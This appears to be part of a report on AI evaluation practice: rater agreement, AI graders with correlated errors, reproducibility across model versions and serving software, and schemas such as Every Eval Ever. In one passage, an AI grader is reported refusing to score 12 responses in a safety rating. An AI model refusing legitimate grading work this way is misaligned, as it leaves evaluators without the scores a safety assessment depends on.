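Experts can even disagree about which rules apply. In a study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, all five experts classed a tool for ranking job applicants as high-risk under the Act. For a tool that analyses medical scans and predicts body statistics, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one couldn't tell. A detailed rubric for high-risk systems won't help assessors much if they disagree about whether a system is high-risk.

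The lowest agreement was among highly qualified assessors. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to invented users with mental health problems. The rubric described every level of its eight factors, and the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater still ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies that might support suicidal thoughts than about replies on ADHD.

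Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for clarity about an AI's limits, and almost always gave a 2 when a more lenient colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

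Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences reflect clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't resolve them. This seems only partly right. The rubric's writers could have specified whether a reply needed an explicit reminder, and the scores would probably have been closer together. But they would then have decided a disputed clinical question for everyone who used the rubric.

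None of these studies had two professional teams assess the same working system from start to finish, each with its own interviews and requests for evidence. Agreement between such teams would probably be lower, because they would collect different evidence as well as score it differently.

### AI models as graders

Expert assessors are expensive, so developers and researchers increasingly have AI models apply the rubric, with some good results. Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same task as their legal experts and compared each model's scores with the experts' median. Quadratic-weighted kappa ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's scores were within one point of the experts' on all but seven of the 120 excerpts. Some models scored too high, though. The score from o3 mini was above the experts' median on 54.2% of the excerpts and below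 it on only 1.7%. These are 2025 models, so current ones may do better.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) used two AI graders to help rate the safety of 18 models. The graders agreed with human raters about as well as two humans agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.82. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. These missing scores are a problem for a safety rating because the responses a grader refuses to score may be among the most harmful.

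In a study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, an AI grader matched the experts' majority rating of correctness and completeness on all 37 legal requirements sampled. This result looks better than it is, because the majority had rated nearly all of the requirements correct and complete, so a grader that approved everything would have done nearly as well.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a harder test on nine sets of human judgements about essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On one set, a baseline that ignored the text matched 60.0% of the human scores, more than any of the three language models in their main comparison. On learner essays, the AI graders' average kappa with the human scores was 0.18, compared with 0.50 between the human raters. On five other sets, the AI graders matched the human scores roughly as well as the human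 raters matched one another. A good result on one kind of text is weak evidence about another, so Calderby would need to test an AI grader on its own case notes before relying on it.

### Why nine graders may count as two

Having several AI graders vote can correct the mistakes of any one grader, and it works well if their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether they are, using nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators.

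To measure how much nine votes were worth, Kohli borrowed a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine graders count as nine votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1. Kohli measured r at 0.391, so nine graders count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more graders hardly helps, because at this level of correlation even an unlimited number would count as fewer than 2.6 votes.

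The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas graders with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. If their errors had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no unanimous wrong answers. Kohli also found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on three other datasets. Ten human annotators provided more, an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

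*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported that AI models often make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is greater between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. The last finding suggests choosing graders from different companies, but this would have helped little in Kohli's panel. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than the rest, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

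All of Kohli's tasks had a few fixed answers, and several of the models are now old. Rao and Callison-Burch found much the same in September and October 2026 with newer models and graded rubrics. On all seven sets with ordered levels, the AI graders agreed with one another more than with the human scores. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing out any reasoning and so might have been expected to make different mistakes. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models made the same errors too. The rubrics may be partly responsible. Most of the AI graders scored lower than the humans on six of the seven sets, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed unwritten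 conventions.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) cite Kohli's result in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* and argue that an AI auditor built on the same model family as the system it audits will tend to miss the same faults. Under their formula, if the system and the auditor each miss a fault 20% of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time. Nobody has measured the correlation for a real system and its auditor, so these figures only illustrate the argument. Still, if Eastmoor's tool tends to leave out changes of medication, a grader built on the same model is a poor choice for finding those omissions.

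### Agreement is not correctness

Kohli's 29 unanimous errors show that assessors can agree perfectly on a wrong answer. This can happen with people too. If the Eastmoor analyst who accepted wrong dates whenever the month was right had taught a colleague to do the same, their kappa would have been excellent, and both would have overstated the tool's accuracy.

High agreement between criteria can also be misleading. Psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study scored the severity and likelihood of a possible harm separately, but the two scores had a correlation of 0.914. The psychiatrists had apparently formed one overall impression and recorded it twice, so averaging the two scores would count that impression double.

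Low agreement is a bigger problem, because if two assessors give a system a 1 and a 5, at least one score is wrong or the rubric allows both. But assessors can raise agreement by asking easier questions. They would nearly always agree on whether a supplier has a testing policy, but would learn little from the answer about whether the summaries are safe. To check whether scores are correct, assessors need cases with known answers. The councils could delete a fall or an allergy from some summaries and count how many of the deletions each reviewer, human or AI, finds.

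### What raises agreement

An anchor example shows assessors a specific case and the score it should get. The evidence for anchors is mostly indirect. Huang and colleagues' assessors tended to disagree where no specific file could determine the score, which suggests that naming such a file would help, but they haven't tested this. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues gave their experts a description of every level and two worked examples, and Jafari and colleagues also described every level. Neither team had a comparison group without this help. For AI graders, Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work in which yes-or-no checklists raised agreement.

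The evidence for training is similarly weak. Marino and colleagues' experts attended a training session, but two of them still leaned strongly in opposite directions. More practice with feedback might correct a consistent leaning like this, since an assessor who learns that everyone else scores higher can adjust. It is less likely to help when assessors disagree about values, as the psychiatrists did after their 90 minutes of practice. A pilot adds little work. Three members of Siqueira de Cerqueira's team rated ten items before the experts started, and the team rewrote any guidance that someone had misread.

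The best evidence is for double scoring, in which two people score everything independently and the assessor reports the average. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of audiologists score simulated consultations on a 21-item rubric. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.57 for a single rater and 0.73 for the average of two. Averaging makes the score more reliable because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out, but it doesn't make the raters agree more with each other.

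How much averaging ratings helps depends on how closely the assessors agree to begin with. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study raised the overall ICC from 0.269 to 0.525. By the standard formula, reaching 0.75 would take nine psychiatrists, and their average might then reflect a standard that none of them holds.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest an easier precaution for when the councils want to compare two tools, which is to have the same reviewers score both. A reviewer who is strict about one tool will usually be strict about the other. In the study, all four raters scored the AI above the human audiologists, although the gap varied greatly, from 0.64 to 2.34 points on a five-point scale.

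Adjudication, in which assessors discuss their differences and settle on one score, always produces agreement on paper. Huang and colleagues' rule of keeping the lower score is cautious and easy to follow, though it will sometimes mark down a project that has a control but documents it badly. Huang and colleagues did not test whether another pair of assessors would have settled on the same scores. Assessors who adjudicate should keep their original scores, because nobody can measure agreement without them. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel scored AI platforms from 1 to 10, but the researchers did not keep each member's scores, so they could not calculate how far the panel had agreed.

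## Reproducibility: whether a repeated test gives the same result

Suppose Eastmoor's analyst repeats the test six months later on the same 100 sets of notes and gets 88% instead of 92%. The reviewers and their rubric are the same, so the obvious conclusion is that the tool has got worse. That may be right, but a score is the end of a chain of steps, and something could have changed at any of them:

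1. Selecting the test items. After a software update, the same sampling code may pick different notes.
2. Writing the prompt. The analyst may reword it, and software may add hidden markers before the model receives it.
3. Adding worked examples, whose number, content and order can all vary.
4. Naming the model. The supplier may have put a newer version behind the same name.
5. Choosing a provider. Two companies can run the same model with different content filters, or with coarser rounding of its numbers.
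6. Setting the decoding options, which control how the model picks each word and how long its answer may be.
7. Running the harness, the software that feeds the items to the model. It has default settings that the analyst may never see.
8. Scoring. The code has to find the answer in the output before it can mark it.

A single setting can greatly change a test result. An experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) kept the model, the mathematics test, the prompts and the scoring rule the same and changed only the maximum answer length. Accuracy was 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) but 0.08% with a limit of eight, because the shorter limit cut off nearly every answer before it reached a result.

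### One model, eight configurations

Most changes are subtler. Yorke studied several by having OpenAI's GPT-4o sort Prime Minister's Questions by policy topic. Human coders at the Comparative Agendas Project had already sorted 9,061 questions from 1997 to 2008 into 21 topics. Yorke sampled 1,200 of these, taking 60 from most topics so that the rare ones were well represented, and counted GPT-4o's label as correct if it matched the human one.

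The default configuration, which Yorke calls the anchor, gave the model full topic descriptions, a coding rule and six worked examples. The other seven each had a change that an organisation might reasonably make. One left out the examples, and another left out both the examples and the rule. Two had the model reason before giving its label. Of the other three, one included the historical period, one included the MP's party and one allowed free-text answers. Yorke ran all eight in April 2026, then reran the unchanged anchor five times on 1 September.

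Even with the configuration unchanged, any two of the five runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, and 65 questions (5.42%) changed label at least once.

Accuracy varied little across configurations, from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But of the 1,199 questions that every configuration labelled, 291 (24.3%) got different labels depending on the configuration. A second team could get almost the same accuracy as Yorke and still label one question in ten differently.

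All eight configurations agreed on the other 908 questions. On 191 of these, their label differed from the human coders' label. The model isn't necessarily wrong there, since some questions fit more than one topic. For example, when an MP asked in 2006 about a women's refuge in financial crisis, the coders filed the question under Law and Crime, while three configurations chose Social Welfare.

An assessor could raise the anchor's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% by dropping the 291 disputed questions, without changing any labels. The anchor matched the human coders on 717 of the 908 undisputed questions, but on only about 40% of the disputed ones. Dropping the disputed questions removes many of the hard questions, including half of those on public lands.

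Yorke also tried a rule that flagged an output for human review if its score was below 0.99. The score was the highest probability the model gave to a valid topic at a chosen point in its answer. The rule flagged 36.0% of outputs under the anchor, but the share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the configurations. The lowest figure came from one of the configurations with instructions to reason first. There, the chosen point may fall before the final label, so the score may not reflect the model's confidence in that label.

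The overall mix of topics MPs asked about was more stable. The same five topics were the most common under every configuration, although International Affairs overtook Government Operations as the most common under three of them. It did not do so in any of the five unchanged repeats.

Yorke tested one task on one older model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Yorke also ran the repeats about five months after the main experiment, and had used a model name that OpenAI could redirect to a newer version. The other configurations disagreed with the anchor on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, compared with 2.78% for unchanged runs, but Yorke cannot tell how much of that gap is due to the passage of time.

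The original outputs were lost when the cloud environment that stored them was deleted. Usable labels and scores survive for only eight of the 17 configurations Yorke ran in April. With the raw outputs and their token probabilities, anyone could have recalculated the review score at a better point in each answer, or analysed the other nine configurations, without calling the model again. OpenAI plans to shut down both listed versions of GPT-4o on its standard service on 14 January 2027, which also leaves little time for a rerun.

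### Why temperature zero is not enough

Yorke had set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token. In principle, the same prompt should then always produce the same answer. But a hosted service processes many customers' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly alter the model's arithmetic. If two tokens are nearly tied, that small change can reverse which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

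*GYROval* (2026) recounts a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, which ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical once the lab used software whose arithmetic does not depend on how requests are batched. Such software handles about a third less work in the same time. Hosted services do not currently guarantee identical answers.

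These differences often average out over a long test. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of one test at temperature zero differed by at most 13 correct answers out of 1,540. The differences average out less over 100 summaries, and averaging doesn't help a person whose notes got the worse summary.

Eastmoor should therefore run its test several times and report the spread. If five runs on one day gave scores between 90% and 93%, a score of 88% six months later would need an explanation, but 91% would not. Five full runs would produce 500 summaries to review, so the council might repeat the test on only a sample of the notes.

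### A new model under an old name

Many model names are aliases, which a provider can switch to a newer version without changing the name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in 19 months. OpenAI's changelog records another such change, to the alias chat-latest, on 7 October 2026. Only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish a list showing each alias's current version. A council that records only an alias may never find out which version it tested.

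The change can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Testers can usually avoid aliases by requesting a snapshot, a dated or numbered version that should stay fixed, but even a snapshot may give different results later. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had AI models decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, Facchini sent byte-identical prompts to the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1. With 5,400 calls in each run, the pattern of bias was significantly different. The model still offered more money to founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk to about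 four-fifths of its original size.

Facchini calls this version drift, meaning that the provider keeps the same model but changes how it runs, for example by altering its safety filters or default settings. This is an interpretation, because nobody outside OpenAI can see what changed. Facchini also didn't log the version name returned with each answer in the first run, so the test code is the only evidence that the run used the same snapshot. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model itself. For example, from 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

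An overall score can miss changes in a model's behavior between tests. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a measured bias halved between June and August under a fixed model version, while a related component stayed exactly the same. To look for such changes, a tester can save a model's answers to a small, fixed set of prompts, send the same prompts again later, and compare the answers one by one.

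Customers also have to trust the version name that the provider returns. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders confirm that the model they reach is the one in its published safety tests. Such a check seems technically feasible. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a hash, a string of characters that is computed from the version's files and changes if they do.

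### The same model on different software

A council that downloads an open model avoids silent updates, because nobody else can change its copy. But the software it uses to run the model also affects the score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on four tests using six such programs. They kept the model, intended prompts, decoding settings and hardware the same across programs. On a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama.

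Two defaults explain much of that gap. Ollama adds a start marker even when the user supplies a finished prompt, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points. It also penalises repetition, which hurts a model that reasons at length, and turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points. After such defaults were corrected, smaller differences remained, but no program was consistently better or worse.

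The 16.6-point gap was the largest in Pape and colleagues' main experiment, and many of the others were below one point. When they repeated the comparison on a different graphics processor, the largest gap was 17.2 points. In 19 of 20 comparisons, changing the program did not change the order of the models. The choice of program matters most when two models are close or when a system has to reach a pass mark. It can also affect safety, since one model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards varied by 8.9 points between programs.

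Customers of a hosted open model face the same problem but usually can't inspect the settings. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B and found that their scores on questions from a mathematics competition differed by up to 9.5 points. *DiFR* (2025) reports that public providers of Llama 3.1 8B diverged from a reference copy by varying amounts. Heavy rounding of the model's numbers could be the cause, but so could a harmless difference in how a provider formats the conversation, so such gaps don't prove that a provider is lowering quality to save money.

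### Two harnesses, two scores

The best-known discrepancy between harnesses dates from 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, listed a score of 48.8% on its public leaderboard for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Meta's own paper reported a much higher score. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company's staff ran the same test with three programs. The leaderboard's harness, from the non-profit EleutherAI, gave 48.8% again, while the original MMLU code gave 63.6% and Stanford University's HELM gave 63.7%.

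The questions were the same, but the wording around them differed slightly, and so did the scoring:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, so the model could not give any other answer.
- HELM let the model write its most probable answer and marked anything except the right letter as wrong.
- EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, with the letter and the text together.

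The choice of harness also changed the ranking. LLaMA 65B scored 6.6 points higher than Falcon-40B on HELM but 3.9 points lower on EleutherAI's harness. EleutherAI's contributors later changed their scoring to match the original code. Hugging Face published the exact version of each program it had used, so others could repeat the comparison.

Programs can report different results for the same model because they calculate a measure of the same name differently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives two values for the perplexity of Llama 2 7B, 5.47 and 8.79. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Both values come from the same total error, but one program averages it over tokens and the other over words.

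Batzner and colleagues also tried to reproduce published HELM results. They reran 14 benchmarks on three small open models, making 42 comparisons, and converted the official records and their own to a common format to compare individual scores. The age of the models, all from 2023, matters little because most of the problems the team found were in the software and settings.

In three of the 42, the two sides had no test items in common. The benchmark's task is to decide whether two product listings describe the same item, and both sides had drawn 1,000 pairs using the same procedure, data and random seed. But a newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, had put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. Because both sides had numbered their items in the same way, anyone who matched them by number would have compared answers to different questions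 without noticing.

On a reasoning test, the official record for the model Pythia contained only blank answers, all scored zero. Pythia had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer, cutting off everything after it. When Batzner and colleagues reran the test, the model's answers were recorded as text and earned some marks. They used a local copy of the model, whereas the official run had apparently used a hosted provider.

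A third benchmark, WikiFact, uses a temperature of 1, so chance affects the answers. The official and local scores agreed in 92.0% to 92.7% of cases, which Batzner and colleagues consider consistent with random variation. Raw agreement this high can mean little, as with two assessors who pass nearly every system. For example, two independent runs, each with a 4% chance of getting any item right, would also agree on about 92% of items.

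Some disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia, and the records did not contain enough detail about the serving software to explain them.

### What a reproducible package contains

A reproducible package should let another team rerun the test or, failing that, work out why its result differs.

| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The test items themselves, with a hash of the file | The same sampling code may pick different items later |
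| Every prompt as sent, including examples and added markers | One hidden marker can cost several points |
| Model name requested, version name returned, provider, and date of each call | The model behind a name can change |
| All decoding settings, including defaults and the output limit | A short limit can cut off nearly every answer |
| Versions of the harness, serving software and code libraries | An update can change the items or the scores |
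| Raw outputs before any trimming, with token probabilities if available | A blank answer may be the software's fault |
| The rubric or scoring code, and the score for each item | Others can correct mistakes and rescore |
| Results of unchanged repeats | Readers can see how much variation to expect |

An organisation that runs its own model can record all of this. Pape and colleagues advise customers of hosted models to save every identifier the provider returns and to treat the result as dependent on the date of the test. If a routing service chooses the provider, customers should also log which provider handled each request. Eastmoor bought a finished tool and may not see the prompt or the model version, so it would need to ask the supplier for both, preferably in the contract.

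Few researchers record all the details needed to repeat a test. Pape and colleagues looked at 9,018 papers whose authors had run open models themselves, and could confirm a description of the software environment in only 3,860. In the public results that Batzner and colleagues collected, 98% of entries do not identify the platform that ran the model.

Even a well-documented study can give different results when repeated. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) describes a review that found only five studies suitable for reproduction. The researchers repeated each up to 30 times and could not fully reproduce any of them. ACM's badges, which are meant to signal reliable artefacts, did not predict success.

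The best check is to have someone else use the package before the council files it. Eastmoor could send its package to Calderby and see whether Calderby also gets 92%. If the law prevents Eastmoor from sharing case notes, a colleague who had no part in the original test could repeat it instead, and the council could publish a second package built on invented notes.

The package also needs to outlast the service that produced it. Yorke's outputs were lost along with a cloud environment, and OpenAI announced that its hosted evaluation service would shut down on 30 November 2026. A council should keep a copy of its results under its own control and protect it as it protects the case notes the results came from.

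### When the model has gone

Even with a complete evaluation package, no one can repeat a test on a model that has been withdrawn. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found that 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of these relied on at least one version that its provider had retired or marked for retirement, and 34.3% relied on at least one that no longer ran. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used was unavailable. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot, so readers often can't tell which version was used.

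Model retirement can also make biomedical AI studies hard to reproduce. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that 42% of the mentions it analysed concerned a model that had retired by the time the publication mentioning it appeared or was due to retire within two years.

Companies can give short notice before shutting down a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. But in its own list, the notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is dated 14 October 2026, three months before the shutdown. Facchini looked at what six companies promise and found that none guarantees a year's notice. An assessor who plans an annual retest may therefore find that the model is no longer available.

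Dong and colleagues want authors to plan for this when they publish. Authors can release the raw outputs, name an open model as a substitute and report its score on the same test, or state that exact replication will be impossible.

With the raw outputs, a later assessor can check the scoring and correct faulty reference answers, but can't find out whether the model would have produced the same outputs again. Anyone can rerun an open substitute, provided they have also kept the software. If it gets its old score again, the test items, prompts and scoring probably still work as they did, but this doesn't show how the withdrawn model would behave today.

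Testing a retired model's successor is a new evaluation and should not be reported as a reproduction. In Facchini's study, the successors also favoured founders from elite universities, but by different amounts than the original models. In three of the four pairs, the successor was tested a year after the original, so Facchini could not separate the effect of the new model from that of the elapsed time. Only the two OpenAI models could be tested on the same day.

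Eastmoor should therefore run the old and new versions side by side as soon as its supplier announces a change. Eastmoor could then report that the old version scored 92% in March, and that nobody can now repeat the test exactly because the supplier withdrew that version in October. It could also report that a second reviewer rescored the stored summaries and got 91%, and that on the last day both versions were available, the old one scored 92% and the new one 89% on the same notes.

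## Data structures for recording evaluations

Eastmoor could describe its test package in a ten-page memo, and a careful reader would learn which version the council tested, at what settings and on which notes. Reading 200 such memos from 200 councils would take the same person weeks. One council might give the version on page 2, another in a footnote and a third not at all. An AI model could now extract most of these details, but it couldn't recover a version number missing from the memo.

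A schema prevents some inconsistencies and omissions in evaluation records. It is a fixed, machine-readable definition of the fields that a record must or may contain, so the version is always in the same place and means the same thing. Software can check each record as it arrives and reject one that has no score or has "good" where a number should be. A missing temperature setting leaves a visible blank, whereas someone reading a memo may not notice that it isn't there. Anyone can also join records from different sources if the records use the same identifier for the same model. Reporting standards such as STREAM list what a written report should disclose, but a schema also fixes the form of each answer.

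None of this ensures that a record is true. Software can check that 0.92 is a number between 0 and 1, but it can't check whether Eastmoor's analyst was right to accept wrong dates.

### Every Eval Ever, block by block

Every Eval Ever is a schema for AI test results with a public repository of records. It is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions who want to improve how people report AI evaluations. Batzner and colleagues described it in a June 2026 paper. By 4 May 2026, the repository held more than 200,000 results that contributors had gathered from 31 reporting formats. The results covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks (standard tests).

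The project records tests but doesn't run them. Each record describes one run of one model in JSON, a text format of labelled values that people and software can read. The record is divided into five blocks.

The source block shows where a result came from. One field records whether the contributor produced the result or copied it from a paper or leaderboard. Another records whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party, or the contributor. Every record must also include its creation date, and it can include the test date so that readers don't mistake a 2023 score entered in 2026 for a new one.

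The model block holds the names of the developer and the model, and the access route, which is either a hosted service or a local program with its version. The access route matters because the same model can score very differently on different software, as Pape and colleagues found.

Generation settings include the temperature, the output limit and the sequences that make the model stop. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the record shows it as absent rather than giving the usual default, because later readers would mistake that guess for a fact.

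The results block has one entry for each metric, with the score, its possible range and whether a higher or lower number is better. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a measure of toxicity but poor on a measure of coding problems solved. The block can also hold margins of error. It can store levels such as low, medium and high as numbers with their names attached, so rubric scores would fit.

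Item-level data goes in an optional companion file, with one line for each test item. A line can contain the prompt, the output, the reference answer and the score, or a transcript if the model held a conversation or used tools. It can also contain a hash computed from the prompt and the reference answer. Batzner and colleagues used these hashes to catch the mismatched items in their rerun of the product-matching test, because no hash appeared in both sets of records.

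Contributors often have little information to enter. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 formats equally, 23% of results included the temperature and 27% included the hosting platform. When every result counts equally, only about 2% include the platform, probably because a few very large sources leave that field blank. One source, alphaXiv, supplied 71% of all the runs.

### Incomplete records and permanent ones

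Only seven of a record's top-level fields are compulsory, and a contributor can submit a valid record without any generation settings. Requiring them would have produced better records but excluded most published results. Rerunning the tests behind those results would also be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate a cost of about $4,000 to $370,000, depending on the models' prices and whether an AI grader marks the answers.

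The schema requires the name and version of the test software but accepts "unknown" for both, which weakens the compromise. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, shows that the project had not yet decided whether to allow "unknown" everywhere. The summary lists 79 open comments on the schema and none resolved. One of them points out that an average over a whole set of benchmarks, such as a "mean win rate", looks exactly like a result on a single benchmark. The schema, at version 0.2.2, is still a draft, although a lot of data already uses it.

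Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody can overwrite it. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one links to it. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and a reason. This would have helped when Eastmoor found mistakes in its reference answers, because the council could have filed a corrected score, and anyone who had relied on the old one could have seen what changed. The project had had no disputes over contributions when the paper appeared, so the procedure for handling them is untested.

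The maintainers also keep conflicting results. LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores are both valid records, and each is stored with the name of the harness that produced it. In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Leshem Choshen, one of the project's senior leaders, says that "once you have everything in one place, the discrepancies will come to light". The maintainers don't decide which of two sound results is right, which seems wise, but this leaves analysts to find near-duplicates and choose between them. An analyst who averages everything could count the same test twice.

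The project supplies converters for HELM, EleutherAI's harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI, because few people would retype old results by hand. HELM stores each run in several files, so its converter takes the prompts from one, the item scores from another and the averages from a third.

Converters also contain judgements. If an item from EleutherAI's harness has no numeric score, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer as wrong. This turns a missing value into a failure, which is what the rule on generation settings is meant to prevent. To find out how often a model failed, an analyst would have to go back to the original log.

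EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes another converter, which sends results to the model pages on Hugging Face. It first looks for existing scores on the same dataset and task, and flags any that differ. It posts nothing until a person has reviewed the list and confirmed. So far it handles only four benchmarks, compared with the 2,273 in the repository, but it shows how shared identifiers let software detect conflicting scores before the new ones are published.

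### A record of Eastmoor's test

The table below is a mock record of Eastmoor's test, with the schema's field names in plain words. The council reported that the summaries are "92% accurate", and the last column shows whether a reader could fill in each field from that report.

| Field | Eastmoor's record | In the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting organisation | Eastmoor Council | Yes |
| How the result was obtained | The council ran the test | No |
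| Evaluator's relationship to the developer | Independent | No |
| Model | Summariser 3.1; underlying model not disclosed | No |
| Access route | Supplier's hosted service | No |
| Test software | None; staff marked the summaries by hand | No |
| Temperature | Not known | No |
| Output limit | Not known | No |
| Test data | 100 sets of adult social care notes, confidential | No |
| Date of test | 9 March 2026 | No |
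| Metric | Share of statements that are correct | Partly |
| Range and direction | 0 to 1, higher is better | No |
| Score | 0.92 | Yes |
| Sample size | 100 summaries, 1,000 statements | No |
| Item-level file | 100 lines, with a hash of the file | No |

The report fills two of the 15 fields and part of a third. Eastmoor's staff could easily have filled in most of the blanks, because they knew the answers. Only the supplier knows the temperature, the output limit and the underlying model, but the next buyer can at least see from the record what to ask for.

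The item-level file may be the most useful part because it would show how the 80 errors were spread across the summaries. Eastmoor would also have to decide whether each line covers a whole summary or a single statement. A line per statement would work better, because each line has a field for whether the answer was correct, as well as a score, and a summary with nine correct statements out of ten doesn't fit that field.

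Publishing that file would reveal the confidential notes in it. The repository's validator checks that every file a record mentions is present, so Eastmoor probably couldn't submit a record that pointed to a withheld file. It could publish the rest of the record and keep the full version itself. If an auditor later asked for the item-level file, the hash would show whether anyone had altered it.

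The word "independent" in the third row could also mislead. Every Eval Ever defines a first party as the model's developer, which Eastmoor isn't. But the council runs the tool and has money and reputation at stake, so it is hardly a disinterested assessor. The problem is worse for the supplier. If it built its tool on another company's model, it could test its own product and still count as a third party under a literal reading of the definition. The July review lists inconsistent use of this field among its open problems. For bought-in tools, the schema needs separate fields for the evaluator's relationship to the model, to the product and to the service.

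### Evaluation Cards

Records in a common format are still hard to read in bulk. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that combines Every Eval Ever's run data with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. The layer's fields are based on 730 recommendations from 52 papers about evaluation practice, and on interviews with people who run or use evaluations.

The cards replace the usual trio of model, benchmark and score with a path of five levels. Reuel and colleagues' example is the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition problems:

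1. Family: MATH, the group of related benchmarks.
2. Composite: the collection of benchmarks that Artificial Analysis, a testing company, reports together. Some benchmarks don't belong to one.
3. Benchmark: MATH-500.
4. Split: advanced mathematics.
5. Metric: accuracy.

The 0.994 therefore describes one part of one version of MATH, a detail missing from the original statement. Eastmoor's result could likewise include a separate split for notes that mention a safeguarding concern, so that a reader could see whether the tool was also 92% accurate on those.

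Software then computes four signals for the results:

| Signal | What it checks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record has the temperature and output limit, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents | Ignores random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | How many of 28 documentation fields have content for a benchmark | Measures presence, not quality |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries | Relies on the evaluator's own description |
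| Comparability | Whether scores differ between set-ups or between reporting parties | Uses one threshold for every metric |

EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* formally defines a result entry as a triple, r = (m, b, μ), where m is the model, b is the path down to the split and μ is the metric. For each field f, pop(f, r) is 1 if the entry has a value for f. An entry has a reproducibility gap if any required field is empty.

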